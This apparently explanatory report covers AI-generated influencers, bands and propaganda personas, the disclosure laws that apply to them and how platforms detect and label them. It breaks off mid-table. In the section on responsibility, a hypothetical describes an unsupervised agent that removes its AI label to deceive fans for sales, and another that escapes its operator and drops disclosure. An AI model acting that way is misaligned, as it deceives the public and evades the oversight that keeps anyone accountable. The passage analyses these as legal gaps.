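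A video made for profit can still spread a false belief. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump posted two clips from a popular YouTube account that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. One viewer with a large following can give a channel far more reach than its subscribers do.

### The soldier and the nurse

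The Instagram account of "Jessica Foster" showed a blonde American soldier who posed with a fighter jet and appeared to walk across a tarmac with Trump on the day the strikes on Iran began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the account had gained over a million followers in four months, that Foster was probably AI-generated and that there was no public record of her service. Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed* says that such personas can make money through subscription platforms, but there seems to be no reliable figure for Foster's income.

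Foster's account no longer exists, but someone has apparently reused the character. On November 1, 2026, an account on X posted a picture of "Anna Blackwell", another supposed soldier traveling with Trump. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the picture was AI-generated and that Blackwell appeared to be based on Foster.

Emily Hart, an AI-generated nurse run by an Indian medical student called Sam, had a much smaller audience but a better-documented business. Mediaite put her following at more than 10,000. Sam said that output from Google's Gemini described targeting conservatives as a "cheat code" for success. One Emily Hart post claimed that Democrats protested against immigration raids because half of their voters were being deported, according to KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*.

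Sam also tried a left-leaning persona, which failed. According to Moneywise, he told *WIRED* that Democrats recognized AI slop and ignored it, while Trump's supporters were "super dumb". His experience with two accounts is poor evidence about millions of voters. The left-leaning persona may have been less well made, or Instagram may have shown it to fewer people. Instagram banned Hart in February 2026 for fraudulent activity.

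Hart's slogans were probably meant to attract paying customers, men who already agreed with them, rather than to convert anyone. The posts might have made those men's views more extreme, but nobody surveyed the followers before and after they saw them.

Other accounts use AI-generated service members to provoke emotion. PolitiFact found TikTok and YouTube channels full of videos of them crying about their families and fallen comrades. One video on a TikTok account called "Usa Soldier Life" had more than 764,000 views. An advocate for military families warned that such videos could deepen division.

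### Campaigns that set out to persuade

Some operators have a political aim. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) described at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted divisive videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The network took footage of real influencers, some of them Canadian, gave them AI voices and altered their lip movements to match scripts that were often AI-written. It was almost certainly run from outside North America. Its 3,201 videos got 22.1 million views in about three months, an average of roughly 6,900 each. Viewers who recognized an influencer might have trusted the videos more because of the parasocial relationship they already had with that person.

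On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced action against two other campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to support seven fake journalists, who placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

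The Russian campaign ran a fake research center in Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These researchers did much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports for their superiors.

In the Russian operation with the widest reach, operatives said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The deception had a visible effect on the politician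 but hardly converted them, and it didn't depend on an AI persona.

OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The publications already had an audience, while the fake accounts had none.

### From a view to a changed mind

Sceptics have good reason to discount large view counts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-enabled influence campaigns mass-produce poor material that hardly anyone engages with. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told LAist in 2024 that AI can generate content but doesn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people credibly.

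The best argument for taking the risk seriously is that an entertainer with a real following has already solved much of the problem of reaching people. A million people had chosen to see Foster's posts, while the Iranian commenters had to get the attention of strangers. But an audience may not follow a performer to a new subject. The automated TikTok accounts lost viewers after they switched to health supplements.

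A political post may persuade only a small fraction of even a loyal audience. Suppose 200,000 of a persona's million followers see the post. If 80 percent of them already agree with it or can't vote in the country concerned, that leaves 40,000 people to persuade. If one in a hundred of those changes their mind, the post has persuaded 400 people. All three shares are guesses. A persona that posts every day for two years might persuade far more people, or it might keep reaching the same 400.

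The profit motive makes a planned persuasion campaign less likely in most of these cases, but it doesn't limit the effect on viewers. Those who believed that Walmart was leaving California were wrong whether the channel's operator wanted votes or ad revenue. An operator working for profit could also sell a large political audience to someone who wants votes.

No published study appears to have measured whether a claim changes fans' beliefs more when it comes from an undisclosed AI performer they trust than when it comes from a stranger. The Zurich accounts hid that they were AI, but the people they persuaded weren't fans. Neuro-sama has devoted fans but is openly AI, and nobody seems to have tested what she could persuade them of.

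## What must be disclosed by law?

Presenting an AI singer or model as human is illegal in some places but not in others. The European Union now requires a label on most realistic AI personas that earn money, and China requires one on nearly all AI-generated content. In the United States, the rules mainly cover advertisements, sales and chatbots, so an AI band can still release songs there without telling listeners that it is AI. Prosecutors charged Michael Smith over fake listening, not for failing to disclose AI.

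### The European Union's three duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It distinguishes *providers*, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use a system in their work. The operator of an AI persona is normally a deployer. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, three duties matter most for entertainment:

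- A provider whose system talks directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- A provider whose system generates sound, pictures, video or text must give its output a *provenance mark*, which is machine-readable data or a watermark that records how a file was made.
- A deployer must tell the audience when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake.

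Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule could apply to an automated news site, but probably not to the YouTube channels whose actors read out scripts that seem to be AI-written, because the faces are real and viewers hear the script rather than read it.

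Audiences can't see or hear a provenance mark, so the operator also has to add a label that they will notice.

The EU postponed only the marking duty, and only for systems on the market before August 2, 2026. Their providers had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Operators got no extra time to label deepfakes, but they don't have to label older ones, so The Velvet Sundown's 2025 albums are exempt.

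### Is an invented singer a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Velvet Sundown's fictional singer, Gabe Farrow, doesn't resemble anyone in particular, so on a plain reading a picture of him might not count as a deepfake.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a broader view, under which the person shown only has to be someone who could plausibly exist. Realistic AI-generated personas count as persons. The rule doesn't cover elephants driving cars or dragons. It probably also doesn't cover the realistic monkey on the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost when the monkey does something no real monkey could do.

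How EU law treats most AI influencers depends on this interpretation, which isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. An operator could reasonably argue that if lawmakers had wanted to cover invented people, they would have left out the word "existing". The best reply is that the rule is meant to reduce deception, and an invented nurse can deceive people just as effectively as a copy of a real one.

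The test under the guidelines is how the content would appear to its likely audience, including children and people who know little about AI. Whether the operator meant to deceive anyone is irrelevant.

### Art and hobbies

A deepfake that is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still be disclosed, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The notice can go in a film's credits or next to a song in an app, for example.

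The word "evidently" limits the defense that an AI influencer is just a fictional character. The audience has to be able to recognize the work as art or fiction, but Emily Hart's followers saw what looked like a real nurse's account. The guidelines treat AI-generated music in the style of existing artists as artistic, but they don't extend the lighter duty to a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product just to show how it works. If a work is both informative and creative, the normal labeling rules apply.

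The deployer's duties don't cover purely personal, non-professional use. Someone who posts deepfakes on social media for fun doesn't have to label them, but someone who regularly earns money from them does. This may exempt a persona's early posts, since an account usually needs a large audience before it earns anything. An operator who planned from the start to sell subscriptions would have trouble arguing that the use was personal, but a regulator would need evidence of the plan.

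EU law also covers operators outside the EU if they can foresee that people in the EU will see the material. Posting it on the open internet is enough. The operator of an Australian AI influencer could therefore have to label the material for viewers in Spain.

### Labels, signatures and fines

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) describes what a good label looks like. A picture or video carries an icon with the letters "AI" that viewers can see without clicking. Audio starts with a short spoken notice in plain language. In long or live programs, the notice is repeated where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as ads. The words "virtual soul" on Aitana López's profile would not meet this standard.

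The code is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the law. According to the European Commission, 266 organizations had signed by November 18, 2026. The signatories to the section on provenance marks include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include the makers of the tools behind Xania Monet's songs (Suno), Thy's voice (ElevenLabs) or Janie's videos (xAI and Minimax). Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 50 where it applies to them.

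National regulators do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever is lower, so an operator with a turnover of €48,000 a year, the low estimate for Aitana López, could be fined at most €1,440. If a label reduced revenue by 31.5 percent, as much as one reduced clicks in an advertising test, the operator would lose €15,120 a year. A single fine would be a weak deterrent, though a regulator could impose more than one and order the operator to comply.

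### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York became the first US state to require labels on AI-generated actors in advertisements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. The state enacted the law on December 11, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) notes that the Trump administration announced an executive order that same day aimed at overriding state AI rules. The law still took effect on June 9, 2026.

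The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that creates an advertisement for its products or services to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer in it, meaning a digital figure that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real one. The act therefore clearly covers invented people, whose status is uncertain under the EU's definition. It also covers figures made with an ordinary "software algorithm", so a computer-drawn character such as Lil Miquela might count even if nobody used generative AI.

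New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising exempts audio ads and ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. Ads for films, games and other expressive works are also exempt if the synthetic performer's role in the ad is consistent with its role in the work. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated game character that also appears in the game's advertising. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services aren't liable for ads they carry.

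The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define a violation, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*. If a brand runs 50 unlabeled posts, the penalty could be $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one violation or $246,000 if each post counts separately. The law also doesn't name an enforcer or give viewers an express right to sue. Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce it.

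An advertiser must give the notice only if it has "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic, so a brand that hires an influencer without asking whether she is synthetic may not have to give it. The influencer's operator may not have to either, because the law applies to people who deal in the advertised product, and the operator doesn't sell it. EU law instead requires the operator who uses the AI to label the content, and does not require this of a brand that commissions an ad without controlling the use of AI.

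The law covers only advertising, but the bill's official justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, includes the claim that synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative".

### California's bot and AI transparency laws

California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, defines a bot as an online account on which "all or substantially all" actions or posts are not the result of a person (Akin Gump, *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). This definition excludes Janie, whose videos Olivia Moore chose and posted herself.

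The duty to disclose is narrow even for a real bot. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only when the person using the bot intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. They must also intend to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. A bot that chats with fans to keep them watching free videos would probably fall outside the law, unless the chat also promoted something. A bill to amend the law passed one house of the legislature in June 2025, but a committee in the other house held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*.

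The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, mainly regulates companies that make AI tools. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The makers of these systems must put a hidden mark in the output, offer users a visible label and provide a detection tool. Users can leave the visible label off. The National Law Review notes that the act covers pictures, video and audio, but not text.

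The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A company that omitted the hidden marks for 30 days could owe $150,000. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms will also have to check the content they distribute for provenance data, according to CalMatters. That should make hidden marks more useful to audiences, though a band's operator still won't have to disclose that the band is AI.

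New York and California have specific laws for companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Users harmed by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000.

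### Federal rules on endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has no general rule that performers must disclose they are AI. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, also cover endorsers who only "appear to be" people, so a virtual influencer who praises a product for money must disclose the payment, as a human influencer would. Under the guides, endorsements must also reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience. An AI influencer who says a cream cured her dry skin can't meet that standard, even in a post marked as an ad.

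Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned testimonials from customers who don't exist, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A business would probably break this rule if it advertised in the United States using the invented customers that *The Guardian* found in brands' videos.

These rules concern false claims of experience and hidden payments. An AI influencer that models a dress without comment in a post marked "ad" could comply with them while the dress company breaks New York's law.

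### China and South Korea

China's labeling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, are broader than the EU's. AI services must add visible or audible labels to material that could confuse the public, and hidden marks to generated files. Anyone who posts AI-generated material must declare it. Platforms look for the marks, or for other signs of AI if there are none, and then label the post as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. A service can give a user an unlabeled file on request, but it must make the user responsible for labeling it and keep a record for at least six months, so that a regulator can trace an unlabeled song to the person who requested it.

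South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, mostly requires disclosure from businesses that offer AI products or services. They must label AI-generated output and give clear notice of realistic deepfakes, with a lighter rule for art. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law generally doesn't cover people who use another company's tool to make videos, so the operators of the popular AI-made channels that Kapwing found in South Korea may not have to tell viewers that AI made them.

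### Four cases

The table assumes that each operator earns money regularly, that all the material dates from after August 2, 2026, and that the pictures and voices are realistic. It follows the European Commission's broad reading of "existing persons".

| Case | European Union | United States | Where nothing is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent AI band | The operator owes listeners a light notice with each song, and probably a normal label on photos of the "members". The song generator's maker owes a provenance mark. | In California, the maker of a large song generator owes a hidden mark. | US listeners are owed no notice by the operator. |
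| AI influencer advertising a product | The operator owes viewers a clear AI label. | The product's seller owes New York viewers a notice if it knows she is synthetic. The operator and brand must disclose payment. | A brand that doesn't control the use of AI owes no EU deepfake label. |
| Subscription persona that chats with fans | The chat system's provider owes fans a notice at the start and whenever they ask. The operator owes a label on pictures. | The chatbot's operator may owe fans a notice under New York's and California's companion laws. | No chat notice is due under Article 50 if a person properly reviews and sends each reply. |
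| Agent-run radio station | The operator owes listeners a spoken notice. The agent's provider must design it to tell sponsors that it is AI and whom it represents. | California's bot law may require a notice to sponsors if the agent misleads them to make a sale. | No general US law requires a notice to listeners, and New York exempts audio ads. |

The band is the least certain of the EU cases. A realistic singing voice probably counts as a deepfake because the guidelines include human voices and performances. An instrumental track that imitates nobody is harder to fit into the definition. A synthetic rock band with a singer might therefore have to tell listeners it is AI, even if a synthetic ambient pianist would not.

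The provider of the subscription persona's chat system is responsible for the notice. That is the supplier if the operator rents a ready-made chatbot, but probably the operator if they build one on someone else's model and run it under the persona's name. Either way, the guidelines say the system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks. The models that Gausen and colleagues tested almost never did so when instructed not to, so a persona like Jane would need different instructions in the EU.

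An operator who personally sends every reply doesn't have to give the chat notice but must still follow consumer law. EU traders must describe the main characteristics of what they sell before a customer pays, and the guidelines say these may include a companion service's use of AI. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* adds that a missing AI label could be a misleading omission, particularly in advertising and influencer marketing. A fan who paid for the attention of a woman who doesn't exist might have a stronger complaint under consumer law than under Article 50.

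Whether the station must disclose its use of AI depends as much on the country as on the technology. An Australian commercial broadcaster has to disclose a synthetic voice that hosts a regular program, but an internet station in the United States does not. The agents that emailed journalists for work said they were AI. The EU guidelines would also have required them to say on whose behalf they were writing.

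### Should everyone have to disclose?

Lawmakers could close many of these gaps with a general duty to disclose AI performers, whether or not the performer sells anything. The strongest reason is that undisclosed AI also harms performers who don't use it. Listeners who suspect that a human singer is an AI may like the music less, and the singer can't easily prove them wrong. If audiences could trust that AI performers were labeled, they would have less reason to doubt performers without a label.

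Artists can object that some works depend on the audience not knowing. The EU's lighter rule lets a filmmaker put the notice in the credits, but it still requires disclosure no later than the audience's first exposure. An artist in the EU therefore couldn't lawfully repeat Lil Miquela's story with an AI-generated character and reveal the truth after two years. US courts accept required factual statements more readily in advertising than in art, which helps explain why most American rules are limited to commerce.

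A general duty to disclose AI-generated work also shouldn't expose a singer who hides her name from an employer or a hostile government. An "AI-generated" label doesn't reveal who made a song, but enforcement might identify a human singer if a detector wrongly flagged her song and she had to prove who she was.

"AI-made" is also hard to define. Telisha Jones writes Xania Monet's lyrics, and Suno generates the sound. Thy's voice was cloned from a real employee's. A rule that covered every use of AI would put labels on songs whose producers had only used it to remove background noise, and people would soon ignore the labels. But if the rule covered only fully AI-made songs, an operator could avoid it by adding a human guitar part. The EU guidelines instead base the requirement on whether the AI affects how authentic the work seems, so noise reduction doesn't need a label, but a simulated performance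 does.

A narrower duty to say whether the performer is a real person would avoid much of this difficulty. Jones could use any tools she liked as long as listeners knew that Xania Monet wasn't a human singer. Thy would still be a hard case, because she existed but hadn't spoken the words. The duty also wouldn't cover automated channels with no performer. But with Emily Hart, Bindi Raye and Jessica Foster, the main deception was presenting a nonexistent woman as real, and the operator could have corrected it in one sentence.

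### Who is responsible when an agent hides?

All these duties fall on a person or organization. An AI agent can't owe a fine or be sued, so a regulator has to find its operator. This may be hard even when a person makes all the decisions, as it would be with Breaking Rust or the TikTok network about the US–Canada trade war.

Payments often help trace who runs an account, because a platform that pays royalties or ad revenue has to send the money to somebody. A propaganda network that doesn't seek income leaves less of a trail. China also requires people to register online accounts under their real names, but an operator can still borrow or buy someone else's account.

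Laws that depend on what a person knew or intended may also fail to cover what an AI agent does unsupervised. Suppose the operator isn't checking on the agent that runs Mia, the imaginary synthetic singer. The agent removes "AI" from her profile to gain followers and sells T-shirts to fans who think she is human. The operator didn't intend to mislead anyone, so California's bot law probably doesn't apply. If the operator also doesn't know that the agent has put Mia in the T-shirt ads, New York's advertising law may not apply either.

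EU law handles this case better. The guidelines define a deployer as someone who decides to use a system and what to use it for, even if they have no technical control over it. The operator would therefore still have to label Mia's pictures, whatever the agent decided and whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

If an agent escaped its operator's control altogether, there might be no deployer to hold responsible. The law would still have required the provider to design the system to disclose that it was AI and to mark its output. But an agent that had moved to a modified open-weight model might no longer do either.

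## What do platforms require, and do they enforce it?

Most large platforms ask operators to declare realistic AI material, and several look for it themselves, but they miss a lot of it. For years, platforms usually just labeled the undeclared material they found. In 2026 Spotify began leaving AI personas out of its recommendations, as Deezer already did with AI-generated tracks, and YouTube began withholding some payments.

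### The published rules

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven platforms had rules about AI-generated material, and 18 of those had rules on disclosing or labeling it. Thirteen of the 18 described their own methods of detecting it. Only five threatened to penalize people who repeatedly failed to disclose, and only two described a way to appeal a wrong label. The study covers the platforms' published rules, which may differ from what they do in practice.

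The study left out the main music streaming services, and several platforms have since changed their rules. The table describes the rules in late 2026, except that the disclosure rules for TikTok and Instagram date from mid-2025.

| Platform | What must be disclosed | By whom | Can AI material earn? | If nobody discloses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic AI scenes, and AI music that is a video's main focus | Creator | Yes, from ads, unless it is repetitive. Fully AI-generated tracks get no subscription money. | Label, removal or suspension from earning |
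| TikTok | Realistic AI pictures, video and sound | Creator | Yes, under the usual conditions | Usually a label, if TikTok notices |
| Instagram | Realistic AI video and sound | Creator | Yes, mostly through sponsors and other sites | Label, then penalties for repeat offenders. Instagram removed some posts in September 2026. |
| Spotify | Nothing, but artists can volunteer it | Artist or distributor | Yes | A badge and no recommendations for AI personas |
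| Deezer | Nothing, because Deezer runs its own detector | Nobody | Yes, for genuine plays | Label and no recommendations |
| Apple Music | AI's part in artwork, recordings, compositions and music videos | Record label or distributor | Yes | Unclear |
| Bandcamp | Not applicable | Nobody | No, it bans music made wholly or largely by AI | Removal |

Apple's tags apply when AI made a "material portion" of the work. PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels* notes that it is unclear what happens if a record label doesn't declare AI use. Spotify's credits for AI use in a song are voluntary. The company has warned that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used", according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

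Some services now ban AI music rather than try to separate the acceptable kind from the rest. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, was early to do so. The streaming service Tidal followed in November 2026, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026).

### Realism, authorship and spam

Platforms have three kinds of rules that an AI persona or automated channel might break, and each misses cases that the others cover.

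Realism rules apply if the audience could mistake AI material for the real thing. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic scenes that never happened, but not cartoons, AI-written scripts or clones of their own voices. It would have required a label for Janie, the invented student, but not for "William", the actor reading scripts that seemed to be AI-written.

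In mid-2025, Instagram's realism rule didn't require users to label AI-generated still pictures, although Instagram might label them itself. Many AI influencers post mainly still pictures.

Authorship rules depend on how much of the work AI did, regardless of whether anyone could be fooled. Pixiv, a site for artists, requires a label if AI did all or most of the production, even on a picture of a dragon. YouTube's music rules make a similar distinction. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) explains that a track made entirely by a generator counts as fully AI-generated even if a person refined it over many prompts. A track with a singer's recorded vocals over AI-generated strings is only partly generated. Xania Monet's songs would probably count as fully generated, although Telisha Jones writes the words and is open about using Suno.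 An operator who hides the use of AI but records a real guitar part might keep the subscription money that Jones would lose.

Spam rules cover mass-produced content, whether or not it is made with AI. YouTube doesn't pay channels for videos that appear to be made from a template with little variation. In July 2026 it renamed this policy and added examples, including repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress and unrelated AI clips joined together to shock people. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the rules had not changed. The rules could cover an automated channel that posts videos of rescued cats, but probably not The Velvet Sundown's two albums.

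The July guidance also bars channels from earning money if an AI persona poses as a human expert and gives advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics, but it still allows an AI comedian to earn.

In September 2026, Spotify introduced an AI Persona badge for profiles whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic AI-generated person. Spotify says the badge has nothing to do with how the music was made, so someone who generates every song but appears under their own name and face doesn't get it. An operator might avoid the badge by replacing the band's photograph with a drawing. Most of Michael Smith's acts, such as Camel Edible, were little more than a name, so the badge might have missed them too.

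### How platforms find undisclosed AI

*Self-declaration* is the cheapest method. YouTube asks creators about AI use when they upload a video, and adds a label if they answer yes. This works well with honest people who know the rules, but Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) observes that bad actors won't reliably report themselves.

On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the subscription revenue it shares out, although its general guidance still promises creators that disclosing AI won't affect what they earn. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, quotes YouTube's explanation that this money "should benefit the people who make the music". A distributor that truthfully declares a track to be fully AI-generated therefore now gives up income. YouTube can also classify tracks itself, including when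 the distributor leaves the question blank.

*Provenance marks* don't depend on the uploader's honesty, provided they survive. Nine of the platforms in Gao and colleagues' study looked for them. Many AI tools use a standard called C2PA to attach a signed record of a file's origin. If that record shows a video is fully AI-generated, YouTube adds a label that the creator can't remove, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

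A record attached to a file doesn't carry over when someone films the screen, and many apps discard it when they compress a video. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. A watermark hidden in the picture or sound is harder to remove, but heavy editing can damage it, and a platform has to know which watermark to look for. Operators can also choose a tool that adds no mark.

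*Classifiers* are programs trained to tell AI material from human work. They learn the traces left by particular generators, so they may miss material from a new generator until someone retrains them. In 2024, researchers at Deezer reported that their experimental detector was 99.8 percent accurate in tests, but warned that altered audio or an unfamiliar generator could fool it.

YouTube began using classifiers to label realistic AI videos in May 2026. Creators can usually remove the label by answering no to the question about AI use. This lets them correct mistakes quickly, but it also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels. The main deterrent is that YouTube may review the video, permanently restore the label and suspend repeat offenders from earning money.

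*Checks on payment and identity* are meant to identify the person behind the accounts. If YouTube stops paying one channel, its owner is not allowed to use others to get around the decision. Suppose an operator has 100 automated channels that each earn $36 a month. Losing one costs the operator $36 a month, but if YouTube links them all to the same person and closes them, the loss is $3,600 a month. YouTube can also delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates, and it may refund advertisers.

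These checks work better if companies share what they know. Venable suggests that a fraud warning from one platform should reach the others. Smith went on collecting songwriting royalties for five years after a distributor first questioned his plays. But if a shared warning is wrong, a musician would be in trouble on every platform at once.

### When the detector is wrong

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still wrongly flag many people's music as AI-generated, because it checks so many tracks. In April 2026, Deezer was receiving about 95,000 tracks a day that weren't fully AI-generated, or roughly 35 million a year. The first row of the table uses the maximum error rate Deezer gives for its detector, and the other two use higher rates assumed for a worse detector.

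| Human-made tracks wrongly flagged | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 3,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 350,000 |

The reliability of each flag also depends on how common AI-generated tracks are. If a detector caught 99.8 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-made tracks, it would flag about 74,850 AI tracks and 950 human-made ones a day on Deezer, where 44 percent of uploads were AI-generated. About one flag in 80 would be wrong. If only 1 percent of uploads were AI-generated, the same detector would produce 998 correct flags and 990 wrong ones per 100,000 uploads, so about half its flags would be wrong.

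Most wrongly flagged tracks would earn very little. But if a service stopped paying during a two-month appeal, a singer who earned $6,000 a month would go without $12,000, at least until the appeal succeeded. GeekRadar notes that YouTube's December announcement gave neither an error rate nor a timetable for royalty appeals.

A service can reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a track, but it will then miss more AI tracks. It can use different standards for different penalties. A wrong label is easier to undo than two months without pay, so a service could reasonably label a track based on a classifier's result alone but require a person's review before withholding money.

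### How much gets labeled

Audits found that platforms left much of their AI material unlabeled in 2025. Stanusch and colleagues found that only around half of the AI material in their June 2025 TikTok searches had an AI label. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had one, though the sample is very small. Over 80 percent of the AI material was photorealistic, so cartoons that needed no label explain little of the labeling gap. The group's later study of automated TikTok accounts found a similar gap.

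Some labels were also easy to miss. TikTok accepted a hashtag as disclosure, even if viewers had to open the full description to find it. Instagram showed its label in its app but not on its website.

TikTok labeled 8 of Janie's 20 videos in August 2026, a smaller share than in the 2025 searches. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Olivia Moore had deliberately left the labels off Janie's videos and TikTok had to detect all 8 itself, while the 2025 figure includes videos whose creators had disclosed their use of AI. One account also can't show whether labeling improved or worsened overall in 2026.

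Since May 2026, YouTube has placed its label for realistic AI content directly below ordinary videos and on top of Shorts, where it is easier to see. Labels for animated AI videos are still in the expanded description. Music Business Worldwide points out that this gives musicians a reason to choose animation over photorealism in their AI videos.

### Channels removed and channels unpaid

YouTube has closed some very large automated channels. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a total of 4.7 billion views. At the $2 per thousand views implied by Kapwing's estimates, those views would have been worth about $9.4 million. If YouTube had been paying the channels, their operators had probably received most of that money before the closures.

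Those sixteen channels are a small part of the business. The popular AI-made channels that Kapwing found in South Korea alone had nearly twice as many views. YouTube also terminated 20 channels linked to the network of hired political presenters, and it has stopped paying several channels that published fake AI-generated film trailers. These cases show that YouTube acts against some successful channels, but they don't show how many it misses.

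More than 20 million videos reach YouTube every day, so its reviewers can't watch them all. When they check whether a channel should earn money, they may focus on its main theme, newest videos, most-viewed videos and those with the most watch time. As a result, an operator with hundreds of small channels may escape scrutiny for longer than one with a single popular channel.

Human creators who never show their faces say that the crackdown has hurt them too. Videos that narrate history over old photographs, with the same opening every week, may look automated even when a person makes them. YouTube is testing surveys that ask viewers to identify AI slop, and viewers may be just as likely to identify dull human work as slop. The rule against repetitive videos applies to the whole channel, so one wrong decision by YouTube can end all of a creator's income from the platform.

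### Checking that a singer is human

Spotify has also tried marking human artists. Its Verified by Spotify badge, launched in spring 2026, is for artists who show signs of being real, such as linked social media accounts, steady listening, merchandise or concert dates. People review profiles as part of the process, and AI personas aren't eligible, according to AlternativeTo's *Spotify is rolling out verified badges for artists*.

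By August, Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, covering more than 99 percent of the artists that listeners search for. That percentage leaves out artists people hear without searching for them, and The Velvet Sundown's listeners mostly came across the band on playlists. A new human singer with no merchandise or concerts may also lack the verification badge, and listeners might start to take its absence as a sign of AI.

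An operator could easily fake some of the evidence, such as social media accounts and a T-shirt shop, but a concert requires a person to sing on stage. Spotify now also shows every artist's release pattern and live history, a feature it compared to nutrition labels on food, according to The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026). Anyone who checked this information would find it odd if a band had released two albums in 15 days and played no concerts.

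Unlike these checks on invented performers, other tools protect real performers from imitation. YouTube is introducing software that looks for AI copies of a participating artist's singing voice and lets the artist ask for the copies to be removed. The software can't help with an invented singer such as Gabe Farrow, because there is no original voice to match.

### What each measure costs the operator

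Labels, lost recommendations and lost payments affect different businesses. The table compares three operators. A synthetic band gets 1 million plays a month at 0.3 cents each. An AI influencer's followers spend $2,000 a month on a separate subscription site. A bot scheme also produces 1 million plays. The example assumes a label reduces the first two operators' business by 10 percent, and that 60 percent of that business comes from recommendations. Both figures are guesses, though the first is close to how much labels lowered listeners' ratings of songs.

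| Monthly income | Synthetic band | AI influencer | Bot scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Label only | $2,700 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
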